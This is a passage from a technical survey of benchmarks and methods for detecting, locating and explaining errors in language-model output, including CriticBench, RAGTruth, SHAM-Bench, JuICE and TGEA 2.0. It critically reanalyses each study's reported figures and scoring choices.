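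| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Of the critiques with the right verdict, 68% were of high quality, compared with 78% of those with the wrong verdict, so a right verdict did not indicate a better critique. Tang and colleagues write that CriticBench wrongly accepts about 30% of low-quality critiques, but their table implies 86% (26.0 out of 30.1).

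A model that locates an error may not understand it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that picked the same faulty step as the annotators in a problem about handshakes, but then changed the answer to 22 instead of 12.

One reason for the mismatch is that models tend to give reasons even for implausible answers. *EVADE* (2025) had models explain the possible labels for pairs of sentences, where the label records whether one sentence follows from the other. Human annotators explained only the labels they found plausible, while the models tended to explain every label, so *EVADE* had to add a separate step to check which explanations were valid.

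*HuDEx* (2025) presents a detector trained partly on explanations written by Llama 3 70B. It kept an explanation only if the accompanying verdict matched the gold label, and 93.7% did. This filter doesn't catch wrong reasons given for correct verdicts, so the detector could have learned from faulty explanations.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), which studies attacks recorded in computer logs, scores explanations only where the verdict was right. This measures explanation separately from detection, but it can make a cautious detector look better than it is. A detector that finds 20% of errors and explains 90% of those correctly has explained 18% of all errors. One that finds 60% and explains 70% of those correctly has explained 42%, yet its explanation score is lower. Benchmarks therefore need to report the detection rate, the explanation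 score and their product.

### Explaining false statements in the news

*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with separate tasks for locating, classifying and explaining false spans. Its 280 fake news stories were written by people, not language models, and each is paired with the real story it distorts. Two annotators compared each pair sentence by sentence. They labelled most false spans "inconsistency", where the fake story changes a detail, or "no mention", where it adds something new, and used templates to write the explanations for both types.

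The 15 models tested were poor at locating the false spans, with a best F1 of 0.30 for exact matches and 0.43 for any overlap. The annotators reached about 0.70 and 0.85 when compared with each other. To test explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the models the gold spans and types, then compared each answer with the annotators' using ROUGE-L and a similarity score from a sentence-embedding model.

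| Model | ROUGE-L, no example | Similarity, no example | Similarity, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The results don't fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that current models have "mature and stable" abilities to generate explanations. Given which words are false and that the real story never mentions them, a model can take most of the explanation from the template. This is probably also why ROUGE-L is around 0.6 here and 0.09 in TGEA.

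Better explanations may even receive lower scores. Models with extended reasoning mostly did worse than similar models without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models tried to work out why a span had its label when they only had to fill in the template, but also note that reasoning sometimes led to more descriptive and helpful explanations.

### Using reasons to match errors

*JuICE* (2026) uses rationales to decide when two spans mark the same error. The benchmark contains 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in models' answers to everyday requests from four countries. Native speakers and two models marked the errors and gave a reason for each. The marked words alone often don't show what is wrong. In a scene at a Seoul sports bar, for example, the error span is "soda", which is odd only because people there would normally drink beer during a big football match.

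To decide how much overlap to require, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B compare pairs of spans, one from the dataset and one from a detector, and judge from both rationales whether they described the same problem. An IoU threshold of 0.2 agreed best with these judgments, with an average agreement F1 of 0.79.

With a threshold of 0.2, marking only "archery" in the archery sentence would pass (an IoU of 0.50), and marking the whole sentence would narrowly fail (0.18). Marking "shot put" would still fail, even though the reason for marking it is the same as the annotators'. Matching rationales directly could give credit for that answer, but every score would then depend on a model's judgment. Currently, the rationales only help to set the threshold, and a detector that marks the right words for a bad reason gets full credit.

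Native speakers also reviewed the marks before they entered the dataset. Depending on the country and language, they accepted 64–87% of the errors another person had found and 84–93% of those the models had found. The models may have picked clearer errors, or a fluent explanation may make people more willing to see an error.

### Ratings by experts and by models

Human ratings avoid the problems of word-overlap scores, but they need a clear question and a check on the raters' reliability. For *HalluScope* (2026), a system that diagnoses false statements about images, three annotators rated 50 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they identified the cause, helped with the correction and drew on the image. The average rating was 3.89. On the cause, pairs of annotators were within one point of each other 70.7% of the time. This may not be the good consistency the researchers call it, because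 two people choosing at random among 3, 4 and 5 would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

Explanations can also be worse for some kinds of error than for others, which an overall average rating doesn't show. *KEA Explain* (2025) describes a system that explains hallucinations in summaries by looking for conflicting facts. Its explanations averaged ratings of 4.85 for the most serious hallucinations, 4.15 for a middle group and 3.15 for the slightest, which a reader would be most likely to miss.

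It helps to ask evaluators more specific questions. In *Leveraging Prompt-Tuning for Bengali Grammatical Error Explanation Using Large Language Models*, Maity and Deroy (2025) had language instructors check separately for wrong error types and wrong explanations, and included a human expert's explanations for comparison. But an explanation has to fit the expert's error type, so a reasonable explanation of a different type counts as wrong.

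Using a model as the rater is cheaper than using people. In the study of attack logs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored explanations an average of 0.2 points lower than people did on a five-point scale. A small average difference can still hide large disagreements in both directions. A model that compares explanations with a reference may also reject good ones. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) reports a case where an annotator wrote that a length limit had cut the answer off, while a model's explanation was that the answer was incomplete. Both were right, but the judge model marked them as not matching.

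*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies explanations of what parts of a language model respond to, rather than explanations of errors, but it measures how often faulty evaluation causes low scores. People examined 100 explanations that a judge model had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to poor reference labels and 11% to the judge, so by their count more than half of the apparent failures were not the explainer's fault.

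### Whether an explanation helps

Another approach is to test whether an explanation leads to a better result. In RealCritic, a model reads a solution to a maths or science problem, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The score is the share of final answers that are correct. About half of the 2,093 original solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. Of the six models tested, o1-mini did best with an average of 65.6%, while GPT-4o averaged 55.1%.

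A model can do well on this test by ignoring the faulty solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with their instructions and a later check. Even so, GPT-4o scored 58.6% when it solved the problems itself, and four of the six models scored higher that way than by critiquing. The final score therefore depends heavily on how well a model solves problems and can't be used to isolate what the critique contributed.

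Giving an explanation to someone else is a cleaner test of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
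| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer did worse than the AI alone, and people who also saw its explanation did better, but they still left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected. The explanations gave reasons for an answer and did not point out errors, so the result may not apply to finding errors. The same design would work for that task. One group of editors would see the marked words and another would see the marked words with an explanation, and the experiment would compare how many errors each group repairs and how many correct passages it spoils.

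## Fine-tuned and prompted detectors compared across datasets

Most experiments so far tested a detector on one dataset, often the one it was trained on. Anyone checking new text needs to know how well fine-tuned and prompted detectors work on text from other sources, but researchers have only recently compared the two across many datasets. In the first careful tests of prompted detectors, in 2024, they looked like a poor alternative to fine-tuned ones.

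### ReaLMistake and the detectors of 2024

For ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues wanted natural errors that people could judge objectively, in tasks that GPT-4 often failed but that need only high-school maths and facts from Wikipedia. They began with four questions that have definite answers: is the reasoning valid, does the response meet the stated requirements, does it stick to the supplied text, and are its facts right? They then designed tasks to produce errors of these four kinds.

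- In the maths task, a model writes a problem and its solution to meet two to four requirements, such as including a given phrase or using only whole numbers.
- In claim checking, it has to compare every part of a claim with extracts from web pages.
- In the answerability task, it gets a factual question that may contain a small false detail, inserted by GPT-4, or a cutoff date that makes the question unanswerable. The false details are planted, but the errors in the responses are natural.

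Fourteen academics spent about 90 hours annotating the responses, or six minutes per response, and dropped 3.8% as unsuitable. When three annotators judged a sample of 210 responses, their average F1 was 95.7%.

The table gives precision, recall and F1 in percent for GPT-4's responses. The models' figures are averages over four prompts.

| Detector | Maths problems | Claim checking | Answerability |
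|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 88.9, 59.5, 70.9 | 95.0, 11.9, 20.8 | 88.2, 12.6, 22.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.9, 35.9, 50.1 | 78.2, 38.6, 48.9 | 74.9, 26.4, 38.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.0, 75.3, 59.5 | 62.4, 83.2, 69.9 | 65.2, 79.3, 69.8 |
| Marking everything | 62.1, 100, 76.6 | 62.9, 100, 77.2 | 62.1, 100, 76.6 |
| Experts | 100, 81.8, 90.0 | 95.5, 95.5, 95.5 | 95.0, 86.4, 90.5 |

Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models on six sets of responses, and only one of the 72 F1 scores was higher than flagging every response as wrong would achieve. GPT-4 scored 90.8% on maths problems written by Llama 2, where flagging everything scores 88.9%. GPT-4 seldom flagged a correct response, but it missed almost nine in ten errors on two of the tasks.

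F1 gives a misleading ranking of the models on claim checking. Llama 2 scores 49 points higher than GPT-4, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 85% of the correct responses, so it could hardly distinguish them from incorrect ones. GPT-4 flagged about 1% of the correct responses. It could detect some errors but had a very high threshold for reporting them.

Changing the prompt didn't fix this. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible answers raised recall considerably on average, but hardly affected the strong models. Voting over several samples, voting among models and writing out the evaluation steps didn't help either. These models are more than two years old, so their recall is weak evidence about current ones.

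### RAGTruth and the detectors trained on it

Fine-tuning looked much better at the time, mostly because of one corpus. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had six models write nearly 18,000 responses: answers based on three retrieved passages, overviews of restaurants and bars based on Yelp records, and news summaries. Two people annotated each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. The second figure is high for spans, perhaps because the annotators could check the source material.

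Under the strict annotation rules, a statement that the source material doesn't support counts as an error even if it is true. It is also an error to state that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field in its record is blank. A fine-tuned detector can learn such rules from examples, while a prompted one needs them stated in its prompt.

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 15,000 of the responses and compared it with a prompted GPT-4-turbo on the other 2,700. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 78.7% at classifying whole responses and 52.7% at marking the erroneous characters, while GPT-4-turbo scored 63.4% and 28.3%.

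Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, got slightly better results from a model one-thirtieth the size. They used ModernBERT, a 2024 relative of BERT that accepts much longer texts. Their detector reads the material, the question and the response together and gives each word-piece of the response a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring pieces above 50% form a span. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, had an F1 of 79.2% for responses and 58.9% for characters. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic by training on errors that a language model generated.

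Their recall figures also show that 160 of the 900 answers, 579 of the 900 overviews and 204 of the 900 summaries in the test set contain errors. GPT-4-turbo had 100% recall and 64.3% precision on the overviews. Since 579 is 64.3% of 900, it must have flagged all 900 overviews.

Some of the fine-tuned detectors' success may come from clues unrelated to the errors. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 8.1% of GPT-3.5's contain an error, compared with about half of the smallest Llama 2 model's. Flagging every answer from the Llama and Mistral models and none from OpenAI's would get an F1 of 70% on the whole corpus, compared with 60% for flagging every answer. A detector could get part of this advantage by picking up on writing style. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*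 (2025) also warns that artifacts in RAGTruth may correlate with its labels, and recommends reporting separate scores for each task.

### SHAM-Bench: seven detectors on nine datasets

To test whether such results hold on other datasets, Huang and Lane combined RAGTruth's test set with five other human-annotated collections into SHAM-Bench. The benchmark has 6,461 responses in nine datasets, covering six tasks: open questions, questions about a supplied text, data-to-text writing, biographies, summaries and translations. GPT-5 retrieved source material for the datasets that had none.

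Five of the seven detectors mark individual words as errors. The Llama 2 detector by Niu and colleagues and LettuceDetect were trained on RAGTruth, and FAVA was trained on planted errors. PsiloQA's detector, which is also a ModernBERT model like LettuceDetect, was trained on answers that models gave without the necessary source text and in which GPT-4o marked the errors. The fifth is GPT-5-mini with reasoning, prompted with instructions and a few worked examples. The other two detectors, MiniCheck and AlignScore, only judge whole sentences.

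The table gives word-level F1, averaged over the responses in each dataset. The overall score is the plain average of the six tasks.

| Dataset | Words that are wrong | PsiloQA | LettuceDetect | RAGTruth detector | FAVA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers | 4% | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.695 | 0.603 |
| RAGTruth, overviews | 4% | 0.089 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.243 | 0.528 |
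| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.053 | 0.695 | 0.835 | 0.761 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 15% | 0.225 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.387 |
| Zhou, summaries | 47% | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.357 | 0.228 | 0.514 |
| Zhou, translations | 14% | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| FAVABench, answers | 14% | 0.210 | 0.242 | 0.327 | 0.235 | 0.260 |
| Mu-SHROOM, answers | 33% | 0.556 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |
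| HalluEntity, biographies | 23% | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Overall | | 0.239 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.381 | 0.498 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest overall score only because of the datasets it was trained for. It averages 0.78 on the three RAGTruth datasets, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5-mini. On the other six, it averages 0.37 and GPT-5-mini averages 0.46. RAGTruth makes up 41% of the benchmark, and Huang and Lane acknowledge that this gives detectors trained for it an advantage.

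GPT-5-mini also has the most consistent scores of the five, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across the six tasks, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector. However, much of that difference comes from the RAGTruth detector's very high scores on RAGTruth itself, and GPT-5-mini's lowest score on any one dataset (0.260) is below the RAGTruth detector's (0.323).

When Huang and Lane scored whole sentences instead of words, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.691. The RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect both scored 0.638, MiniCheck 0.632, AlignScore 0.595, FAVA 0.540 and PsiloQA 0.484. One FaithBench example shows why GPT-5-mini benefits from sentence scoring. In the source, about 55% of a university's undergraduates come from Mississippi, but the summary describes the student body as "55% undergraduate". GPT-5-mini marked every word the annotators had marked plus twice as many others, so it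 scored 0.5 for words and 1 for sentences.

Huang and Lane call FAVA "surprisingly weak" on FAVABench, which comes from the same project as FAVA, but they used different metrics from the original evaluation. Mishra and colleagues scored whole sentences and reported an F1 of about 80% for detecting any error. In SHAM-Bench, FAVA scores 0.235 at the word level and 0.392 at the sentence level. The sentence-level score is about half the original, but it is an average over responses, and Huang and Lane used fewer responses and different reference texts. All the detectors they tested do badly on FAVABench, where the best word-level score is 0.327.

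### What marking nothing would earn

The high scores on RAGTruth need a closer look because most of its answers and summaries contain no errors. Huang and Lane don't state how they score an error-free response, but they report that one model averaged 0.13 on such responses without reasoning and 0.67 with it. They must therefore give a score of 1 when a detector correctly marks nothing, as is common.

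Under this rule, a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.82 on the RAGTruth answers, 0.36 on the overviews and 0.77 on the summaries. Only the RAGTruth detector beats all three scores. GPT-5-mini scores well below them on answers and summaries, and FAVA scores below them on all three. Over the whole benchmark, a detector that marked nothing would score at least 0.24, about the same as PsiloQA's detector.

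Appendix B of the SHAM-Bench paper defends F1 on the grounds that the many correct words can't inflate it. That holds within a single response, but averaging over responses lets error-free ones dominate. If p is the share of responses with an error, u the share of error-free responses that the detector leaves alone, and F its average F1 on the others, then its score is

$$S = (1-p)\,u + p\,F$$

Because F lies between 0 and 1, the score sets limits on u:

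$$\frac{S-p}{1-p} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{S}{1-p}$$

On the RAGTruth answers, where p is about 0.18, GPT-5-mini must have marked something in at least 27% of the error-free responses. The figure is at least 91% for PsiloQA's detector and at most 16% for the RAGTruth detector, so the RAGTruth detector is better here at leaving error-free responses unmarked. Some of GPT-5-mini's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed, since the labels in these datasets are often wrong.

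Scores are lower when the counts are pooled. Niu and colleagues, who scored by characters, reported an F1 of 58.2% for their detector on answers and 38.8% on summaries. SHAM-Bench reports 86.5% and 83.5% for the same design.

About 91% of the older summaries from Zhou and colleagues contain an error, and most of the summaries are one sentence long, so flagging every sentence would score about 0.91. The best sentence-level result on this dataset, from PsiloQA's detector, is about the same, at 0.906.

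### Detectors that reproduce their training data

Huang and Lane compared the share of text that each fine-tuned detector marked as wrong to the share that was wrong in its training data. In RAGTruth's training summaries, usually only a small share of the words is wrong. The detector trained on them marked similarly small shares in every set of summaries, including FaithBench and the Zhou summaries, where far more of the text is wrong.

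PsiloQA's detector makes the opposite mistake and marks too much text as wrong. Errors occur in 96% of its training examples, so it had few correct answers to learn from. On the biographies, its recall was 0.99 and its precision 0.24. Since 23% of the words there are wrong, it must have marked nearly every word.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Part of it is easy to correct in principle. A detector that outputs probabilities has absorbed the prevalence π of its training data. If the prevalence in use is π′ and the errors themselves look the same, its probability q should become q′, where

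$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector was trained on responses of which 96% contain an error, and is then used on responses of which 18% do. If it assigns a 99% probability that a response is wrong, correcting for the lower error rate reduces that probability to 47%.

Huang and Lane did not test such a correction, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from prevalence alone. The datasets also differ in subject, in the models that wrote the text and in what their annotators counted as an error. Adjusting the cutoff can't make a detector recognize a new kind of error. AlignScore, for example, scores only 0.290 at the sentence level on the restaurant overviews, probably because it had never learned to check text against structured records.

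Huang and Lane recommend training data that contains plenty of rare errors and also preserves, or explicitly models, the error rate expected in use. They say that balancing the classes is not enough.

### Reasoning and prompt optimization

Reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's overall score from 0.425 to 0.498 and that of the much smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.298 to 0.442. But Qwen3-4B got worse on biographies, and Olmo 3 7B's score fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on the RAGTruth answers. These results contradict Huang and Lane's own statement that reasoning helped every model on every task.

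The table splits the gains by averaging over RAGTruth's three datasets and over the other six.

| Model | RAGTruth, no reasoning | RAGTruth, reasoning | Others, no reasoning | Others, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Almost all of Qwen's improvement with reasoning is on RAGTruth, where it marked fewer error-free responses. Olmo seldom marked anything without reasoning, and with reasoning it improved on the datasets with more errors. The Olmo comparison is less direct because it uses two separately trained versions of the model. Reasoning seems to have helped these two small models mainly by correcting their tendency to mark too much or too little text.

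Huang and Lane also let a program called MIPROv2 rewrite the instructions to maximize F1 on 45 examples. This changed the overall scores by 0.01 or less. All three models improved on the RAGTruth answers and got worse on open questions. Huang and Lane blame the small number of examples.

Olmo's results suggest that the program also exploited the score for error-free responses. With the new instructions, Olmo's score rose to 0.790 on the RAGTruth answers but fell from 0.495 to 0.360 on the overviews. Its precision and recall on the overviews were also 0.36, which is what a detector that marked nothing would get.

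### Stronger models and subtler errors

GPT-5-mini is a small model, so SHAM-Bench doesn't show what the best prompted detectors can do. *JuICE* tested several stronger prompted models on cultural and linguistic errors. In the table, a marked span counts as correct if its IoU with a gold span is above 0.2.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
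| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The precision figures are probably too low. Native-speaking reviewers accepted 84–93% of the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had found for the dataset. Newer models from the same companies are unlikely to be wrong half the time, so many of their supposed false alarms are probably reasonable objections that nobody had recorded or that one of the two reviewers rejected.

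Recall is more informative, though it may favour Google's and OpenAI's models, since their predecessors found some of the gold errors. No model's recall was above 0.48 on the errors that people had found. Models were best at spotting obvious language mistakes and errors in checkable facts. They were worst at noticing that something essential was missing, with a recall of 0.19–0.31 among the six best models. They also often missed choices that are possible but odd, such as putting a character from Bangladesh in a coffee shop when local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

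Giving Gemma definitions and examples of each error type raised its recall from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowered its precision from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 rose by only 0.01. When the examples covered only the obvious types, recall fell for four of the five subtler ones.

### A prompted model against fine-tuned ones in Japanese

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared fine-tuned and prompted detectors on newspaper articles. People, not language models, wrote the articles, but the task is the same. The researchers sorted the errors in 234 published corrections into types and wrote programs to insert seven of these types, including wrong names, dates and units, and Japanese characters replaced with others that sound alike.

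Two 8-billion-parameter models were fine-tuned on about 69,000 texts, and GPT-5.4 was given six examples in its prompt. None of the models could look anything up.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, six examples | 78.7% | 38.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-Swallow, six examples | 45.0% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-Swallow, fine-tuned | 49.2% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 4, six examples | 51.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
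| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 56.7% | 21.1% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning more than tripled Qwen's F1 on the Japanese texts, but it still scored 16 points below GPT-5.4, even though the same programs had inserted the errors in the training and test texts. On RAGTruth, a fine-tuned model with fewer than a billion parameters beat GPT-4-turbo. The most likely reason for the difference is that RAGTruth supplies the source material, so a detector only has to compare two texts. Detecting most of the Japanese errors requires knowledge of the world. Larger models have more of this knowledge, and fine-tuning on error labels adds little of it.

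The fine-tuned Qwen beat GPT-5.4 on errors that made a sentence ungrammatical or looked wrong on their own. Iwamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning helps with easy errors. Qwen may also have learned to recognize traces left by the replacement programs.

GPT-5.4 did worse on real mistakes, with an F1 of 16.9% on 147 errors that the newspaper had printed and later corrected. These errors are unusually hard to detect because professional editors had already missed them, and many may be impossible to detect without looking something up. The fine-tuned models were not tested on them.

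### Tags, positions or copied words

LettuceDetect assigns a probability to each word of the text it checks, but a prompted detector can only generate more text, which a program must then match to the words being flagged. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares the main ways a model can mark those words. For the archery sentence, a model could repeat the whole sentence with tags around "archery players", give the position as characters 10 to 24, or copy out just the two words.

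The table shows GPT-5-mini's F1, in percent, for identifying both the right characters and the right category. In the last task, which is artificial, the model has to find certain occurrences of a pattern in random words.

| Output format | Grammatical errors | Translation errors | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in a full copy | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Positions | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Positions, with numbers added to the text | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
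| Copied words | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Copied words and which occurrence | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Marking errors by character position alone is unreliable because models can't count characters well. Copying the phrase is especially a problem for finding errors because models tend to correct the phrase as they copy it, so the copy no longer matches the text. Semin and colleagues developed a decoding method that lets a model copy only words that are in the text. With it, Qwen3-8B's F1 on grammatical errors rose from 12.1% to 17.4%, still well below the 27.2% it reached with tags. The method needs access to a model's word probabilities, so it doesn't work with GPT-5-mini.

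Tags gave the most consistent results, but using them requires the model to write out the whole text again. The average translation in this test has 250 characters and about two errors. For a text like this, the formulas of Semin and colleagues give an output of roughly 310 characters with tags, 110 with copied words and 40 with positions. The difference is much larger for long texts with few errors.

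On translation errors, tagging the errors and copying out the erroneous words gave almost the same results, and reasoning didn't help Qwen3-8B either. All the translations in this test contain errors, so a model could not improve its score by learning to leave error-free translations unmarked. SHAM-Bench uses the copied-words format. A better format might raise GPT-5-mini's scores a little, but it would not fix a detector that flags the wrong things.

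### Choosing between them

Fine-tuning is most useful when one system produces a large volume of similar text, the source material is available and people have already annotated a good sample. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 responses per second on a single GPU, so it could check 100,000 responses in under an hour. The RAGTruth detector also raises fewer false alarms than GPT-5-mini on text similar to its training data.

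An imperfect detector can still help choose between responses. Niu and colleagues used theirs to choose between responses by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to the same 450 requests. Responses chosen at random contained an error 52.4% of the time, compared with 41.1% for those with fewer marked spans. When they accepted only responses with no marked spans, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 requests were left without a response.

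A prompted detector makes more sense than a fine-tuned one when the text is of a new kind, when noticing the errors takes general knowledge, or when nobody has annotated any examples. GPT-5-mini had the best word-level score on four of the six SHAM-Bench datasets from outside RAGTruth. If the definition of an error changes, a prompted detector needs new instructions rather than new training data. The model still has to be tested on a sample of the text, because scores in *JuICE* range from 0.29 to 0.51 even among recent commercial models.

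The two approaches can also be combined by training a small detector on a strong model's error annotations, as PsiloQA did with GPT-4o. Sampling a system's ordinary output and keeping the correct responses would avoid PsiloQA's shortage of correct examples, and people could check some of the annotations before training.

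## Experiments that train the text generator on its annotated errors

Annotated errors can also help train the model that writes the text to make fewer of them. Ge and colleagues tested this in TGEA 2.0 on a small Chinese GPT-2 with 12 layers. Four other models wrote the dataset's sentences, so this one learned from their errors.

### Choosing a sentence and predicting a word

In the first test, pairwise comparison, the model gets an erroneous sentence and its human-corrected version and has to pick the correct one. The test set has 3,601 pairs. An ordinary generator can't answer directly, so Ge and colleagues took the sentence it gave the higher probability as its choice.

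In the second test, word prediction, the model must supply the last word of a sentence. The 3,025 test sentences come from news, Wikipedia and web fiction. People wrote them, so the test measures general skill at continuing text and is not directly related to errors.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, including two extra runs from *TGEA 2.0 Supplementary Materials*.

| Training | Pairwise comparison | Last word, first guess | Last word, top three guesses |
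|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.20 | 30.73 | 37.19 |
| Correct sentences | 50.32 | 41.23 | 52.32 |
| Correct and erroneous sentences | 49.65 | 40.91 | 52.23 |
| Correct and human-corrected sentences | 50.57 | 40.80 | 51.20 |
| Mixed training | 73.38 | 32.28 | 42.75 |
| Correct sentences, then mixed training | 74.13 | 34.35 | 45.71 |
| People | 86.79 | not tested | not tested |

### Training on correct sentences

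The simpler method, generative fine-tuning, continues the model's usual training on the 127,684 sentences that annotators had judged correct. It raised word prediction by 10.5 points, but this gain had little to do with the annotation, because adding the 28,818 erroneous sentences changed the result by only 0.3 points. The model probably adapted to the style of the text, since the training and test sentences began from prompts in the same three domains.

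Accuracy on pairwise comparison fell to chance. One likely reason is that all the training sentences came from language models. The erroneous sentence in each pair is also text to which a language model assigned a high probability, while the correction contains words a person chose. More training on machine text could therefore raise the probability the model assigns to the erroneous version.

Sentence length also affects this test. An extra word usually lowers a sentence's probability, which favours the correction when the error is a redundancy and the erroneous version when a word is missing. With TGEA 2.0's mix of errors, a rule that picks the shorter sentence in these cases and guesses in all others would be right about 52% of the time, so even the original model's 55.20% shows little ability to recognize errors.

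### Mixed training

The second method adds a marker after each sentence in the contrastive pairs, 0 for an erroneous sentence and 1 for its correction. The model learns to predict both the words and the marker. If w_t is a word, s_i a sentence and z_i its marker, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_i \log p(z_i \mid s_i)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The second is the same kind of loss that a detector has.

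Mixed training raised pairwise accuracy by 18 points, but Ge and colleagues also changed how the model answered. The original model compared the probabilities of two sentences, whereas the new one predicted a marker for each, so the gain doesn't show that the model became less likely to write the erroneous sentence. Comparing sentence probabilities after mixed training would have tested that.

If the scores of the two sentences in a pair were independent, the earlier bell-curve estimate implies that the fine-tuned detectors would pick the right sentence in 70% to 72% of pairs, which is close to this result. Mixed training seems to have made GPT-2 about as good a detector as those BERT-style models.

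Word prediction improved by only 1.55 points. Training on correct sentences first raised the gain to 3.62 points, but that stage alone had produced a gain of 10.5 points, so the mixed stage that followed undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

### Why recognizing an error is different from avoiding it

The design of mixed training does little to prevent errors, because the first term of the loss makes erroneous sentences more probable along with correct ones. Only the marker distinguishes them, and it comes after the sentence, too late to affect the wording. A marker placed before the sentence would at least let a user request a correct one.

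Judging a sentence is also easier than writing one. Someone who reads the finished archery sentence can compare "archery players" with "shot put". A model that has written "Japanese archery players won the championship in women's" has made no mistake yet, but it has to avoid many bad continuations, here and at every other step. If it had a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 44 characters, 36% of its sentences would contain an error. Its accuracy at choosing between two finished sentences doesn't measure that error rate per character.

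### The follow-up with larger models

Ge and colleagues applied mixed training to two larger models, PanGu-α and CPM. They then had each model write new text from 100 prompts that had previously led it to make errors, and reviewers checked the new sentences. The paper gives the models' starting error rates in two places but switches which rate belongs to which model.

| Model | Before, in the discussion of this test | Before, in the main analysis | After |
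|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 22.1% | 17.62% | 14% |
| CPM | 17.62% | 22.1% | 13% |

The main analysis is probably right, because its text and figure both show a higher rate for CPM. In that case, PanGu-α improved by less than four points and CPM by nine. With only 100 sentences, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate between 8% and 22%, so PanGu-α's improvement could easily be chance.

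The starting rates come from the whole dataset, but Ge and colleagues chose the 100 prompts from those on which the original models had made an error. If the original models had answered these prompts again with new random choices, they would probably have made fewer errors than the first time, but perhaps still more than on an average prompt. The training may therefore have helped more than it appears from these figures.

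Other features of the test could exaggerate the benefit. The training set contains four-fifths of the dataset's sentences, so the models had probably trained on corrections of many sentences previously generated from these prompts. Training could also have shortened CPM's unusually long sentences, which would leave less room for errors.

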